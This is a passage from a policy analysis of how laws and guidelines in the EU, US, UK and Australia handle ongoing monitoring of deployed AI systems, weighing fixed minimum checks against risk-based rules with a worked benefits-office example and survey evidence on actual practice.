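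The NHS does not define "continuously," so an adopter would still have to work out what it means, a question participants also raised in NIST's workshops. Adopters have another reason to be careful because liability for harm from such technologies remains unsettled, and the NHS warns them not to assume that the developer will be fully liable.

Australia's technical standard for government AI separates mandatory practices from recommended ones. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 38*, agencies must test a system periodically after launch and monitor drift with metrics they have defined in advance. They must also monitor error rates, how staff work with the system, and unintended consequences. For example, the guidance suggests checking whether some demographic groups are missing from the system's users.

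The Australian Government's *Statement 37* recommends thresholds for raising an alert but does not require them. An agency could therefore record a system's error rate every month without deciding what rate is too high. It would still have to ensure that the system's operators know when to intervene, which is difficult without some threshold.

### Why lawmakers leave the amount open

The EU, the US bank regulators and OMB have each recently dropped or loosened a fixed requirement. EU lawmakers say that without a mandatory template, vendors can adapt their monitoring to their own organization. The bank regulators say similar models can pose different risks at different banks, so a practice that works at one may be ineffective at another.

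The benefits office example shows why this is a good reason. The best number of checks for its sorter ranges from about 100 to 400 a month, depending on the cost of an error and how often the error rate rises. A legislature that set a required number would have to choose one for all these cases, as well as for brain scans and job applications.

Lawmakers also lack an agreed technical standard to refer to. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards vendors were supposed to follow were late. A number lawmakers chose without such a standard would be partly a guess, and correcting it would require another amendment.

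### Arguments for and against fixed minimums

A fixed minimum is easy to enforce. If the law required 200 random checks a month, an inspector could count them in the vendor's records. If the law only requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risk, a vendor that checks 20 cases a month can claim that this is enough, and the inspector then has to prove that it is not.

A minimum could also protect people who have no say in the decision. An office that counts only its own cost of $50 per error will make about 200 checks a month, while one that also counts the harm to letter writers will make about 400. A legal minimum of 400 would make the first office check as much as the second. Small organizations without a statistician might also welcome a default number.

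However, the same minimum can be too high for some offices and too low for others. An office that receives 200 letters a month would have to check every one to meet a minimum of 200, so it would gain little from using the model. An office worried about an error that occurs once in 10,000 letters would almost never find one by checking 200 a month.

Organizations can also make a required minimum number of checks without learning much about the model's performance. Clerks could choose typed letters because they are quicker to read, or approve the model's verdicts without reading the letters. Choosing letters at random would prevent the first problem, but an inspector who only counts checks would not notice either one. An office that now makes 400 checks might cut back to 200 if the law required only that many.

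Regulators could avoid some of these problems by specifying what an organization must declare. Before launch, it would state the error rate at which it will act, the smallest decline in performance it wants to detect, and how quickly it wants to detect it. It would then report how many randomly chosen cases it checked and how many were wrong. An office that promised to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% within three weeks, on average, would need to check about ten cases a day, and an inspector could verify this calculation.

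An organization could still choose a very lenient target, so regulators might need to set the targets for the most serious errors. They would at least be debating how much harm is acceptable, which is a better question for a legislature than how large a sample should be.

### What organizations monitor

The available studies mostly ask whether organizations monitor at all or what kinds of data they collect.

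**Medical devices.** *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools included a plan for surveillance after launch. The figure matches one from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, who examined FDA documents for 692 AI devices approved between 1995 and 2023 and counted how many described a prospective study for surveillance after approval. A company may monitor its device without describing this in its application, so the share of devices that are monitored could be well above 9%. It could also be lower, because a company that describes a study may not carry it out.

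**Hospitals.** Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, January 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had evaluated the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had used such data to evaluate them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models locally, which suggests that cost is an obstacle.

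The survey is three years old, and practice may have improved since. A hospital that tested only once, before launch, could also have answered yes, so the 61% is probably higher than the share that kept checking accuracy during use.

**Companies with machine-learning teams.** Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked what information practitioners use when they monitor a system. They held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described real incidents and how they had investigated them. The researchers then listed what each team systematically recorded:

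| Information recorded | Example | Focus groups, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on the model's outputs | Share of positive predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the inputs the model receives | Share of missing values | 5 |
| Actions taken because of the outputs | How often the system intervenes | 4 |
| Outcomes | Share of visitors who buy something | 4 |
| Ways to divide the data into groups | Mobile or desktop users | 4 |
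| Technical performance of the model | Response time | 3 |

The most common measure was therefore a proxy. The equivalent for the letter sorter would be the share of letters it marks as urgent, which stayed the same in May while its error rate rose from 2% to 7%. All three groups that recorded no outcomes were in banking, possibly because some banking outcomes, such as loan defaults, take a long time to appear.

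Teams that recorded outcomes could not always tell from them how well the model was performing. Some participants could not tell whether a change in sales came from the model or from something else that changed at the same time. Others said the system's own actions kept them from seeing what would have happened otherwise, as when a correct medical warning looks wrong because the patient was treated.

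Four of the seven groups were at an early stage, and only one was advanced. The researchers define the early stage as relying mainly on manual work and basic tracking that teams rarely act on. Seven groups are too few to estimate how common any practice is. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and communities for people who run machine-learning systems, so these teams may be more interested in monitoring than most.

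Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or custom-built ones. Some of these respondents may monitor well enough, since a spreadsheet of ten random checks a day would count as custom-built.

Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams in depth for a study of AI agents in production, published in December 2025. They report that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Short tasks in which people are often involved are easier to monitor than long ones, so companies may be limiting what agents do partly because they cannot check more. These figures do not show how many completed tasks people review, and agents have become much more capable since the study.

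### How practice compares with the law's aims

These laws and guidelines are meant to detect declines in performance, reveal serious harm and prevent discrimination. The benefits office can estimate how much checking each purpose would require.

Even the old requirement of an annual review would be far too little by itself to **detect a decline**. If the error rate rises from 2% to 6% at a random time of year, the next review will be six months away on average. In that time, the sorter will handle 60,000 letters and make 2,400 more errors than at the old rate. With ten checks a day, the office would notice after about 13 working days and 258 extra errors.

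The AI Act generally gives a vendor 15 days to report a serious incident after the vendor or deployer becomes aware of it, but the office cannot rely on random checks to **reveal serious harm**. Suppose the sorter overlooks a suicide threat once in 10,000 letters. Clerks who checked ten random letters a day would find such an error about once every 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years. Unless they also searched for dangerous letters themselves, the office would usually learn of the error from a complaint or a death.

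To **prevent discrimination**, the office would have to compare error rates between groups. Suppose the sorter gets 4% of letters wrong for people writing in a second language and 2% for everyone else. Clerks would need to check about 1,140 letters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with an ordinary test at the 5% significance level. Checking them would cost about $11,400. Collecting enough letters would take more than two months, because people writing in a second language send only 500 a month.

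None of the surveys and reviews above shows how many organizations check this much. They do not report how many outputs people compare with correct answers each month, whether those outputs are chosen at random, or how long a decline in performance goes unnoticed. DWP and Stanford have published more about their own checks, but neither has given an error rate at which it would stop using a model.

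Regulators could collect these figures fairly easily by asking each organization how many random checks it made last month, how many errors it found, and when its last alarm occurred. An organization that could not answer would probably also struggle to show that its monitoring was proportionate.
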